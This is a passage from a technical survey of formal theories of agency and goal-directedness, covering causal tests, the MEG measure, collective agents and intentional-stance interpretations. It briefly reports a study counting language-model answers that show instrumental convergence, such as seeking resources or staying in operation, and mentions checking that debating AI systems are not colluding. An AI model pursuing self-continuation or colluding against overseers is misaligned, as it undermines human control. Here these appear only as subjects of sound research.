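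Freezing the parameters does not always prevent adaptation, either. A controller trained on many boilers, some with their buttons swapped, could learn to test the buttons at the start and act accordingly. It would then adapt to a swap even with frozen parameters, and so pass the test for this kind of change without its makers' help. It might still fail the test for a change that never occurred in training, so whether it counts as an agent depends on which changes the experimenter tries.

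### Dependence on the chosen variables

The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* illustrates this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer someone builds from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
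| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

If the standard temperature scale changed, the designer would draw a different blueprint. In a model without the blueprint, the thermometer itself seems to adapt. The two descriptions are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in each model. It is the process that turns blueprints into thermometers if the model includes the blueprint, and which thermometers get made if it doesn't. Each row is a sensible description, but the model alone doesn't determine which variable is "really" the decision.

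MacDermott and colleagues raise the more basic objection that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the mouse's situation with the ice and the cheese using mechanism variables or ordinary ones, but the procedure finds an agent only in the first drawing. The derivation from repeated rounds partly answers this, since whatever stays the same from round to round can count as a mechanism, but it doesn't help with a decision that happens only once.

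### Whether anyone can run the experiments

The procedure requires experimenters to set every mechanism, including the one that determines what the agent values, and to make sure that the agent knows the settings. Experimenters can often simply tell a person, but they must retrain a learning program for every setting.

The number of settings grows quickly. In the mouse example, the choice, the position and the meal each have two values, and the ice and the food supply can each follow four deterministic rules. Finding out what affects the mouse's decision rule can require testing up to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 combinations, and the mouse must learn again whenever the ice or the food supply changes. More efficient search methods exist, but they need further assumptions.

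*Discovering Agents* proposes using the procedure in simulators, where interventions are easy to perform, or as a thought experiment to check whether a graph is right. The recommender and the actor-critic system are examples of such thought experiments, and finding the mistakes in their graphs required only careful thought about how changing one variable would affect the others. The paper contains no experiments on trained systems, and nobody could carry out the full set of interventions on large existing systems.

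### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues propose a graded measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), as an alternative to the yes-or-no adaptation test. MEG treats a system as directed towards a utility function to the extent that the function helps predict the system's behaviour. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it is useful for prediction.

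To turn a utility function into a prediction, MEG considers agents of every level of competence. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, it takes the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing further about the agent. In an MDP, these policies form a family $\pi_\beta$. With $\beta = 0$ the policy is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses better actions more reliably. A negative $\beta$ describes an agent that tries to do badly. The measure is

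$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

where $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

If a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best value of $\beta$ predicts that it will do so with 80% probability, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the utility function predicts its behaviour equally well.

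MEG needs no mechanism variables and is computable for small MDPs, but it measures only the system's current behavior. On the ice, a mouse that always goes right scores the full 0.69 even if it acts from habit and would keep going right after someone moved the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest also measuring MEG under interventions, which would bring back some of the practical difficulties.

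MEG also cannot distinguish means from ends, whereas terminal arrows can. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, the MEG towards the intermediate variable is at least as high as towards the target, provided one considers every possible utility function over each. The mouse on the ice affects its chance of getting cheese only through its position, so its MEG towards the position is at least as high as towards the cheese. The theorem is also useful, because it implies that an agent's effects on the near future can provide evidence of its long-term goals.

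"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The table shows optimal policies for goals of different sizes. The last column uses the best-fitting utility function found with a neural network.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best fit found |
|---|---|---|
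| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of purpose, and the score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows. The best-fit score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if only those squares were rewarded. In the first row, the best fit scores below the true reward, presumably because the search, which guarantees only a lower bound, missed a better fit.

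In another test, the agent made a random move 10% of the time. Its MEG was only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for the best fit. This is probably because MEG is based on a model in which a competent agent is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward, while this agent moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent can therefore have a goal and still score low for it because its mistakes don't fit the model.

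### Whether there is a fact to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. In some of its cases, a mouse cannot affect the outcome, either because there is no cheese or because the same thing happens whichever way it goes. Wandering at random is then as good as any other policy, so MEG is zero for every behaviour. This is less damaging if one reads MEG as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, because a mouse with no influence cannot show what it wants.

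In another example from Rajcic and Søgaard, two mice decide simultaneously while each observes the other's decision. This creates a cycle in the causal graph, and they conclude that modelling goals becomes intractable once agents influence each other. The cycle is partly due to how the example is set up, because neither mouse can see a simultaneous decision before making its own. If each mouse instead adapts to the other's usual behaviour, the cycle is between mechanism variables, which *Discovering Agents* allows. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that finding equilibria can take exponential time.

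Their objection about the description of the goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a margin. An experiment can distinguish any two of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with bread, but somebody has to think of the alternative first, and there is always another possible goal. So an observer has to supply a list of candidate goals, which is one of the choices that make up a reference frame. Once the list is fixed, though, the observer does not determine whether the mouse turns towards the bread.

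### Tests on language models

A system may fail to reach a goal because it can't or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score its abilities allow} - \text{random score}}$$

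All three scores are averages. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with an error of about 10% each time. Two random blocks give 15 cm on average. If a model could average 17 cm with its measuring skill but averages only 16 cm, its score is 0.5.

To find out what its abilities allow, the researchers first ask it for the height of a single block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Other tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of equal height, and building towers despite random slips and irrelevant text.

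Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, were tested in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even in tasks with at most five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

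GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored low because, although they were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The scores therefore did not simply track performance. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed far below its ability.

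These results matter for the adaptation test because the proof that it is correct assumes that agents act optimally. If a model skips measurements, an experimenter might change a mechanism, see no change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that the model isn't pursuing the outcome. Everitt and colleagues mention another possible explanation for a low score. Their test measures directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, but developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead.

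*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agency, describes a more recent test, Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which draws on American case law about intent. Its scale for purpose starts at level 0, where a system only reacts. At level 1 the system can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context. This test measures whether a system keeps its goal despite ambiguity and attempts to redirect it, whereas the adaptation test measures whether a system changes its behaviour when the consequences of that behaviour change. A system that kept its goal but repeated a plan that had stopped working could do well on the first test and fail the second.

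Experiments on behaviour can in principle identify a goal exactly, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that the agent must observe everything, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and that the observer must be free to design those environments. Agents built from language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, so the study also looks for representations of the goal inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard see a related difficulty in training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal states, because researchers have to start with examples they already consider goal-directed and hope the classifier generalises to the rest.

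## When simpler parts form an agent

The tests for finding agents in a causal model start from a fixed list of variables. But the many members of a company or a school of fish may together behave like one agent, which appears when one describes the system more coarsely. A program that starts out choosing at random may also become an agent as it learns, which one sees by following it for longer.

### Agency relative to a goal and a standard

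Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as an agent if describing it as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts what it does. Unlike many philosophers, they don't require the members to share intentions. They use mechanised causal models and define agency relative to a utility and a standard of rationality.

The utility is a function of the model's variables, not a variable itself. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If their utilities were variables, they would be opposites by definition, so no experimenter could change one without changing the other.

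The standard of rationality, or *rationality relation*, lists the decision rules that a rational agent might adopt in each context. A context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. Under the *best response* standard, the listed rules are those with the highest expected utility in that context. A looser standard could also include nearly optimal rules, which suits programs that never fully learn an optimal rule. A variable is an agent for a given utility and standard if its rule is on the list in every context.

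This makes everything an agent for some utility. If all outcomes have the same utility, every rule is a best response, so even a rock qualifies, but we can predict nothing about its behavior from this description. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it responds differently to its direct causes in at least two contexts, as the mouse on the ice does and a rock does not.

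The condition restricts only the behaviour, not the utility, so it excludes less than it seems to. The click predictor in the recommender example changes when users change, so with a constant utility it counts as a non-trivial agent. Calling something an agent is therefore informative only if the stated utility rules out some behaviour. The graded measure of MacDermott and colleagues avoids this because a constant utility predicts behaviour no better than chance and always scores zero.

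### Coarser models whose parts can adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues extend constructive causal abstraction to agents by intervening on mechanisms, so that every agent left alone can adapt to the change. The coarse model may leave some detailed variables out. The function $\tau$ still translates the values of variables, but $\omega$ now translates settings of mechanisms. The coarse model is a *mechanised abstraction* if, for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ can translate,

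$$P_{S(\tilde M;\, y)}(\tau(V)) = P_{S(\tilde M^*;\, \omega(y))}(V^*)$$

Here $V$ and $\tilde M$ are the variables and mechanisms of the detailed model, and the starred symbols are those of the coarse model. $S$ is the set of solutions, which are settings of all mechanisms that are consistent with the intervention and with one another. A game can have several equilibria, so each side is a set of probability distributions, and the two sets must be equal. The abstraction is *strong* if, for each setting of each coarse mechanism, some intervention on the detailed model produces that setting.

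Players who share a goal can still fail this test. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing 0 and both choosing 1 are equilibria, because in either case neither player gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. The detailed model therefore has two solutions while the coarse model has only one, so the pair is not a collective agent, although the Agency Identification algorithm would treat it as one.

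The result changes if each player assumes that the other will respond to its choice. Jørgensen and colleagues call this *first mover* rationality. Both players then choose 1, and the pair forms a single best-responding agent. (If two combinations tied for the highest payoff, the players would also need a common way of picking one.) Whether a group is an agent therefore depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

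### When no agent can appear

Jørgensen and colleagues also give a first theorem that rules out collective agency. Let $S^*$ be a coarse variable that summarises some detailed parts. According to the theorem, $S^*$ is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction.
- The parts have *independent mechanisms*, so their rules stay the same whatever happens to other mechanisms.
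- The coarsening of the direct causes of $S^*$ is one-to-one, so it never merges two detailed settings into one.

For any two coarse contexts, there are detailed interventions that produce them, because the abstraction is strong. The mechanisms are independent, so the parts respond to their detailed causes in the same way under both interventions. The coarsening is one-to-one, so they also respond to the coarse causes in the same way. $S^*$ therefore has the same rule in both contexts.

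Without a strong abstraction, the coarse model could include contexts that no detailed intervention produces, and nothing would restrict what $S^*$ does in them. The coarsening must also be one-to-one, because otherwise a system with a fixed rule can seem to adapt. Suppose a thermostat always switches the heater on below 18 degrees, and a coarse model records only whether the room is below 20. If 30% of the readings below 20 are also below 18 in a mild month, and 80% are in a cold month, the coarse thermostat responds to "below 20" by heating 30% of the time in the mild month and 80% in the cold one.

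The proof also requires a condition that the theorem omits, which is that the coarse model must not leave out an adaptive part that influences $S^*$. Without this condition, the thermometer whose blueprint is left out of the model is a counterexample. The process that turns blueprints into thermometers is an independent mechanism, and the three stated conditions can all hold, yet the thermometer is a non-trivial agent.

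Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help show that AI systems debating each other are not colluding. The theorem could not show this for debaters that learn from each other, because their rules are not independent.

### The actor-critic system as one agent

In an actor-critic system, neither the actor nor the critic pursues the reward, but the system as a whole seems to. Jørgensen and colleagues resolve this with a coarse model that keeps the action, the state and the reward and leaves out the critic.

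Suppose a good state yields a reward with probability 0.9 and a bad state with probability 0.1. Action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The critic's scores are then

$$Q(0) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26, \qquad Q(1) = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

and the actor takes action 1. If experimenters swap the effects of the actions, the scores swap too and the actor takes action 0. In the coarse model, a single agent compares the same two numbers directly and takes the action with the higher expected reward. The models agree for every setting of the mechanisms behind the state and the reward, and also when someone fixes the action. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction and that its one agent best-responds with the reward as its utility.

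*Discovering Agents* had already drawn this coarse graph as a possible description but gave no argument for it. The two descriptions do not conflict. In the detailed model, the actor does not change in response to the swap if experimenters hold the critic's rule fixed. The coarse model has no critic, so it cannot represent this experiment, and anyone who can tamper with the critic needs the detailed model.

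The solution also assumes that the critic scores both actions correctly, although its utility depends only on the score of the action taken. Suppose it scores action 0 correctly at 0.26 and action 1 wrongly at 0.1. The actor takes action 0, the critic's prediction for that action is accurate, and neither can gain by changing alone. The system then receives an average reward of 0.26 instead of the 0.66 available from action 1. The model of Jørgensen and colleagues excludes this equilibrium by giving the critic a rule that computes both scores. In a real system, the actor has to keep trying both actions for the critic to learn both scores, so whether the two parts form a reward-maximising agent depends on how they learn.

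### Countries as agents

A simulation tests how well one can predict countries by treating each as a single agent. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total decide how much to pollute. If country $c$ emits $q_c$ and the world total is $Q$, citizen $i$ has utility

$$U_i = a_i q_c - b_i q_c^2 - d_i Q^2$$

Interventions lower the $a_i$, as a tax or a campaign might. The coarse model gives each country a utility of the same form with its own $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$, which leads to the equilibrium

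$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\, Q$$

Jørgensen and colleagues estimated $D_c/B_c$ separately and trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict each $A_c/B_c$ from the changes in all citizens' preferences. They tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that occur without any intervention. The table shows average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

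| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | citizens report their utilities, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country maximises the sum | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | the country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | one citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first rule was guaranteed to succeed because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form of the country's utility. The country is therefore exactly an agent, and the remaining error comes from the neural network.

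The result for median voting is weaker evidence than it appears. The network outputs one free number per country, $A_c/B_c$, and the equilibrium formula can match any pollution level $q_c$ by setting that number to $2(q_c + Q D_c/B_c)$. Even a country that polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less would fit. The low error shows that pollution depends on preferences in a regular way that a network can learn, but not that the country pursues a goal. A stricter test would let $A_c/B_c$ depend only on the country's own citizens and check whether the formula still predicts how the country reacts to other countries.

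With a random dictator, the same preferences lead to different outcomes depending on who is drawn, so any single prediction has a large error. On each draw, the country still behaves exactly like a rational agent with the dictator's utility, but that utility changes from one draw to the next.

### Whether the members benefit

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when every part of a composite agent gains from belonging to it. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. An agent's welfare is the expected logarithm of its probabilities. A *linear pool* averages the members' distributions, which amounts to choosing a random dictator. A *logarithmic pool* raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them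 together, and rescales the result.

They prove that a linear pool can never make one member better off without making another worse off. A logarithmic pool of two members cannot do so either if there are only two outcomes. Its probabilities lie between the members' own, so if both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

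With three outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose one member assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and the other assigns 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives about 0.918, 0.041 and 0.041. Both members' welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360 because the outcome they both favour becomes more likely. The linear pool lowers it to −0.417.

A group can be an agent without all its members benefiting. For example, a country that uses Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting is exactly an agent, even though many of its citizens would have preferred a different level of pollution.

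### Groups of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests groups of language models for *synergy*, information that several agents carry jointly but none carries alone. It compares the measurements with shuffled data because small samples inflate such measures. In the experiments, ten agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents get no information about the group's size or the others' guesses, only feedback on whether the total was too high or too low.

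*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that groups without special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little alignment. Telling each agent to think about the others made the group's behaviour more stable, and performance improved only when synergy and alignment were both present. Synergy alone is therefore poor evidence of a collective agent. To test for one causally, one could change how the guesses affect the feedback, for example by swapping "too high" and "too low", and check whether the group adapts.

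### How an agent appears during learning

Equilibrium models describe agents after they have learned, whereas *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) starts from the learning process. Its detailed model has a copy of every variable for each turn, plus *update edges*, which are arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms, such as from one turn's reward to the next turn's policy. A *temporally abstracted model* then describes only the states in which learning could end, where the policy no longer changes and the other variables have the same probabilities from one turn to the next.

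In the main example, a learner sees a signal of 0 or 1 and chooses 0 or 1. When the signal is 0, choosing 1 earns a reward with probability $r$ and choosing 0 earns one with probability $0.5 - r$. When the signal is 1, these two probabilities swap, and a reward on the previous turn adds 0.5 to the chance of another. At first the learner makes each choice with probability 0.5. After each turn, it raises the probability of the choice it made for that signal by 0.05 if it got a reward, and lowers it by 0.05 otherwise. A probability that reaches 0 or 1 stays there.

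If $r$ is above 0.25, the best rule is to choose the opposite of the signal, and if $r$ is below 0.25, to copy it. The learned policy therefore depends on the reward mechanism, so the temporally abstracted model has an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy, as a mechanised model does for a decision and its utility. On the first turn, the policy is the same for every $r$. The dependence then develops gradually, so there is no particular turn on which the learner becomes an agent. After ten turns with signal 0, the average probability of choosing 1 is 0.62 if $r = 0.4$ and 0.38 if $r = 0.1$.

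Ånestrand ignores the "low probability" that the learner fails to find the best rule. For signal 0, the learner has only a 2% chance of settling on the worse choice if $r = 0.3$, but a 32% chance if $r = 0.26$. Someone who trained only one learner for each value of $r$ could easily miss the dependence on $r$.

The learner can also determine which environment it ends up in. The next signal equals the learner's last choice with probability $p$ and is the opposite otherwise. If $p = 0$ and $r$ is above 0.25, a learner that has settled on the right response to signal 0 sees signal 0 forever and never finishes learning how to respond to signal 1. Another learner may get stuck with signal 1 instead. In the temporally abstracted model, arrows therefore run both ways between the policy and the distribution of signals.

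Leaving out the earlier turns creates a confounder. With $r = 0.4$ and $p = 0.2$, a trained learner gets a reward on 73% of turns with signal 1. If someone set the signal to 1 on randomly chosen turns, the learner would get a reward on only 68% of them. The rates differ because signal 1 usually follows another signal 1. A reward is more likely on that earlier turn, and it raises the chance of a reward on the next. Ånestrand adds a hidden variable to the abstracted model to represent the influence of the earlier turns.

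A policy that converges does not necessarily belong to an agent, since it might converge to the same value in every environment. Convergence is also a strict requirement. For example, a person's memory keeps growing, so its probabilities never become constant. If one of two learners never converges, we can treat it as part of the other's environment, and the number of agents then depends on how we divide the system into mechanisms and ordinary variables.

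The thesis models an actor-critic algorithm in which both kinds of emergence occur together. Training makes the actor's policy depend on the reward, and the actor and critic form one agent in the coarser description. The thesis consists of definitions and worked examples, without experiments on trained systems, and does not establish when learning converges.

### Following real systems through training

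*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) tracked agents with memory throughout their training by deep RL (reinforcement learning with neural networks). Their choices became less random and less like those of a baseline that always chooses greedily. The paper describes this as a transition from undirected exploration to confident, goal-directed behaviour. The fall in randomness is weak evidence for that, because Ånestrand's learner also settles on a fixed rule at $r = 0.25$, where neither choice is better. The departure from greedy choices is stronger evidence, since it could reflect planning. Testing whether the agents had adapted to a goal would require changing what their actions achieve and training them again.

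Signs of goal-directedness can also decrease during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gave 76 tasks to successive versions of the language model OLMo-3 and counted the answers that showed signs of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as resources or staying in operation. The share rose at the start of the later training stages, then fell during reinforcement learning to 22% at step 800, 17% at step 1,375 and 12% in the released model, below its level before these stages. The last drop is only from 13 tasks to 9, so it could partly be chance. Other language models judged the answers. The experiment did not test whether OLMo-3 would behave differently if its actions had different consequences.

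## Interpreting a system as an agent

The adaptation test compares how a system behaves when its actions have different effects. In another approach, the observer takes the system as it is and checks whether it can be consistently described as having beliefs and goals. This builds on Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as if it were a rational agent. A system may have many such consistent descriptions, and the observer has to choose among them.

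### Internal states as beliefs

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with a machine that receives inputs and changes its internal state. An observer interprets the machine by adding a model and a map. The model $\kappa(h', s \mid h)$ gives the probability that an imagined outside world moves from hidden state $h$ to $h'$ and sends the machine input $s$. The *interpretation map* $\psi$ assigns to each internal state $y$ a probability distribution $\psi(h \mid y)$ over the hidden states, which the observer treats as the machine's belief.

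The interpretation is consistent if these beliefs follow Bayes' rule, as the belief states of a POMDP do. Whenever input $s$ can take the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$, the belief $\psi(h' \mid y')$ must be the result of updating $\psi(h \mid y)$ on $s$ with the model $\kappa$. If an input has zero probability under the model, the next belief can be anything.

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for every "heads" and down by one for every "tails". Suppose the hidden state is which of two coins produces the inputs, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. Each "heads" triples the odds in favour of the first coin and each "tails" divides them by three, so state $k$ corresponds to odds of $3^k$ to 1. At $k = 2$ the belief in the first coin is 0.9. (The formulas printed in the paper give probabilities that add up to one half and favour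 the wrong coin.) The counter's states change exactly as the beliefs should, even though it contains no probabilities and does no multiplication.

The same counter has other consistent interpretations. If one coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, the odds are $4^k$ to 1 and the belief at $k = 2$ is 0.94. The odds at $k = 0$ can also take any value. In another interpretation, both coins are fair and the belief never changes. The counter's dynamics give no reason to prefer any of these interpretations, and an interpretation's model need not match the real source of the inputs, which might not be a coin.

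A machine that stores the numbers of heads and tails separately can have a richer interpretation, in which its state represents a belief about every possible bias of a single coin. The interpretation of the simpler counter can also apply to this machine, because the difference between its two numbers is $k$.

Consistency excludes some interpretations. If a counter stops at a maximum, another "heads" there should triple the odds but leaves the state unchanged, so the interpretation with two biased coins fails. Virgo and colleagues also prove that a machine that can move from any state to any other on any input has only trivial interpretations, in which the belief is the same in every state. This result depends only on which moves are possible, not how likely they are. A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any state would work almost perfectly, but it would still have only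 trivial interpretations.

However, the condition excludes too little for deterministic machines, because every such machine has a consistent interpretation, even if it seems to know very little. We can always imagine a hidden variable that follows the same rule as the machine's internal state and responds to the same inputs. If we interpret each internal state as certainty that the hidden variable has the matching value, the beliefs always update correctly.

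### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs is not yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider machines whose output $\omega(m)$ depends on the internal state $m$. An observer can interpret such a machine as an agent by supplying a POMDP and an interpretation map that meet two conditions. The beliefs must update by Bayes' rule, taking the machine's actions into account, and each output must be the best action for the current belief:

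$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises the expected discounted reward in the POMDP. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine need not receive them.

The boiler controller stores only $k$, the number of warm readings minus the number of cold readings since the last restart, and restarts when $k$ is negative. It meets both conditions if the observer interprets $k$ as odds of $4^k$ to 1 that the boiler is lit and assigns reward to warm readings.

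It meets them under many other assumptions too. Suppose restarts succeed with probability $p$ and the thermometer is right with probability $a$, where $a$ is above one half. The odds in state $k$ are then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^k$$

A restart resets the odds to $p/(1-p)$, so it is worthwhile exactly when $k$ is negative, whatever the values of $p$, $a$ and the discount factor. Observers can therefore interpret the same controller as believing that restarts almost never work or that they almost always do. The theorems that recover definite probabilities from a policy avoid this ambiguity by varying the environment or the goal.

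Biehl and Virgo distinguish consistent beliefs from correct ones. In a cellar where the thermometer shows the opposite of what it should, the controller will keep restarting lit boilers. The interpretation remains consistent because the controller still acts optimally according to its model.

The argument about the imagined hidden variable also extends to actions. If the reward is 1 when the output is the one the machine would produce in the matching state, and 0 otherwise, every deterministic machine is the optimal solution to some POMDP. The definition specifies what a particular interpretation requires, but the existence of an interpretation does not distinguish agents from other deterministic machines. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one example of what an agent could be, and do not claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs.

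### Behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, describe the system as a transducer, specified by how its outputs depend on earlier inputs and outputs, without reference to internal states. They couple it to a *teleo-environment*, an environment that also produces a signal on every turn, either "success" or "nothing". The agent doesn't see the signal, and its goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once.

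They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any action and observation, the rest of the policy is optimal for the rest of the environment. Otherwise, replacing the rest of the policy with a better one would improve the whole policy. An observer can therefore treat the teleo-environment as the agent's beliefs and goal, and update it by Bayes' rule as the interaction goes on.

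The update has to assume that success has not yet occurred, even though the agent can't know this. In one of their examples, success has probability 3/4 on every turn unless the agent has made a wrong move, after which it never occurs again. The right move is 0 before the first success and 1 afterwards. Only the first success counts, so the best policy always plays 0. But after one turn, an agent that updated only on what it had seen would assign probability 3/4 to success having already occurred. It would calculate a 15/16 chance of a later success from playing 1 and only 13/16 from playing 0, so it would wrongly switch to 1.

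One can avoid this adjustment by rewriting the environment so that success occurs at most once. This leaves every policy's chance of at least one success unchanged, and ordinary updating on actions and observations then works.

### Every deterministic policy has a goal

If success is impossible, every policy is optimal, so we learn little from knowing only that a policy is optimal. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a policy is the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment, and they find that this holds exactly when the policy is deterministic.

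They show that every deterministic policy qualifies by building an environment that tests for that policy. Observations are random, and each turn has a 3/4 probability of success until the agent takes an action the policy would not take, after which success never occurs. The policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy might deviate before the first success, so its probability of success is lower.

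For the other direction, suppose a policy sometimes chooses at random. It is then a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is the weighted average of theirs. At least one of them must succeed at least as often as the mixture, so the mixture cannot be the only optimal policy.

Even a controller that always outputs "off" is uniquely optimal for some goal. The environment used to test for this goal contains a full copy of the controller's policy, so anyone who attributes the goal to the controller must already know everything it does and learns nothing new about its behaviour. The theorem shows that being uniquely optimal for some goal is too weak a criterion for agency. It doesn't show that all goals explain behaviour equally well, and McGregor and colleagues note that the same policy may also be uniquely optimal for much less trivial environments.

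The result changes when memory is limited. Their example is a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a problem from game theory. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second one but has no memory and so can't tell whether they have already passed one. The driver can only choose a fixed probability $p$ of continuing at each exit. The driver succeeds by continuing once and then leaving, which has probability $p(1-p)$. The unique best choice is $p = 1/2$, with a success rate of 25%, so a random policy can be uniquely optimal among policies without memory.

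When memory is limited, a policy that is optimal at the start may also stop being optimal later. Once past the first exit, the driver would do better by nearly always leaving than by still leaving half the time. The usual proof that the policy stays optimal fails because the improved policy would continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which requires memory. An observer can still describe the driver as trying to take the second exit, but the beliefs in that description do not update consistently. McGregor and colleagues construct similar failures for machines with more memory. Since every real agent has limited memory, their theorem about consistent updating applies to such agents only as an idealisation.

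### Good regulators and their models

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising the outcome's entropy. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem, the simplest good regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a coarse-grained copy of it. The original setting assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

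The theorem is narrower than its title, because it covers only the simplest good regulators. Suppose a room has two identical radiators and needs one of them on cold nights. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them keeps the temperature as steady as one that always uses the left radiator. The theorem does not apply to the coin-tossing regulator, because its response does not depend on the weather alone. A predictable outcome may also be a bad one, such as a room that is always freezing.

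Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, including those that observe their environment only partly. The agent has an internal state $x$, the environment has a state $y$, and both change deterministically. The observer chooses a *good set* $G$ of pairs $(x, y)$. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ inside $G$ that the pair never leaves once it is there. The observer can then attribute to the agent, in state $x$, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

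$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

These beliefs are sets of possible states, without probabilities. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief must include every state that is still possible. It may include others, since the agent is allowed to forget.

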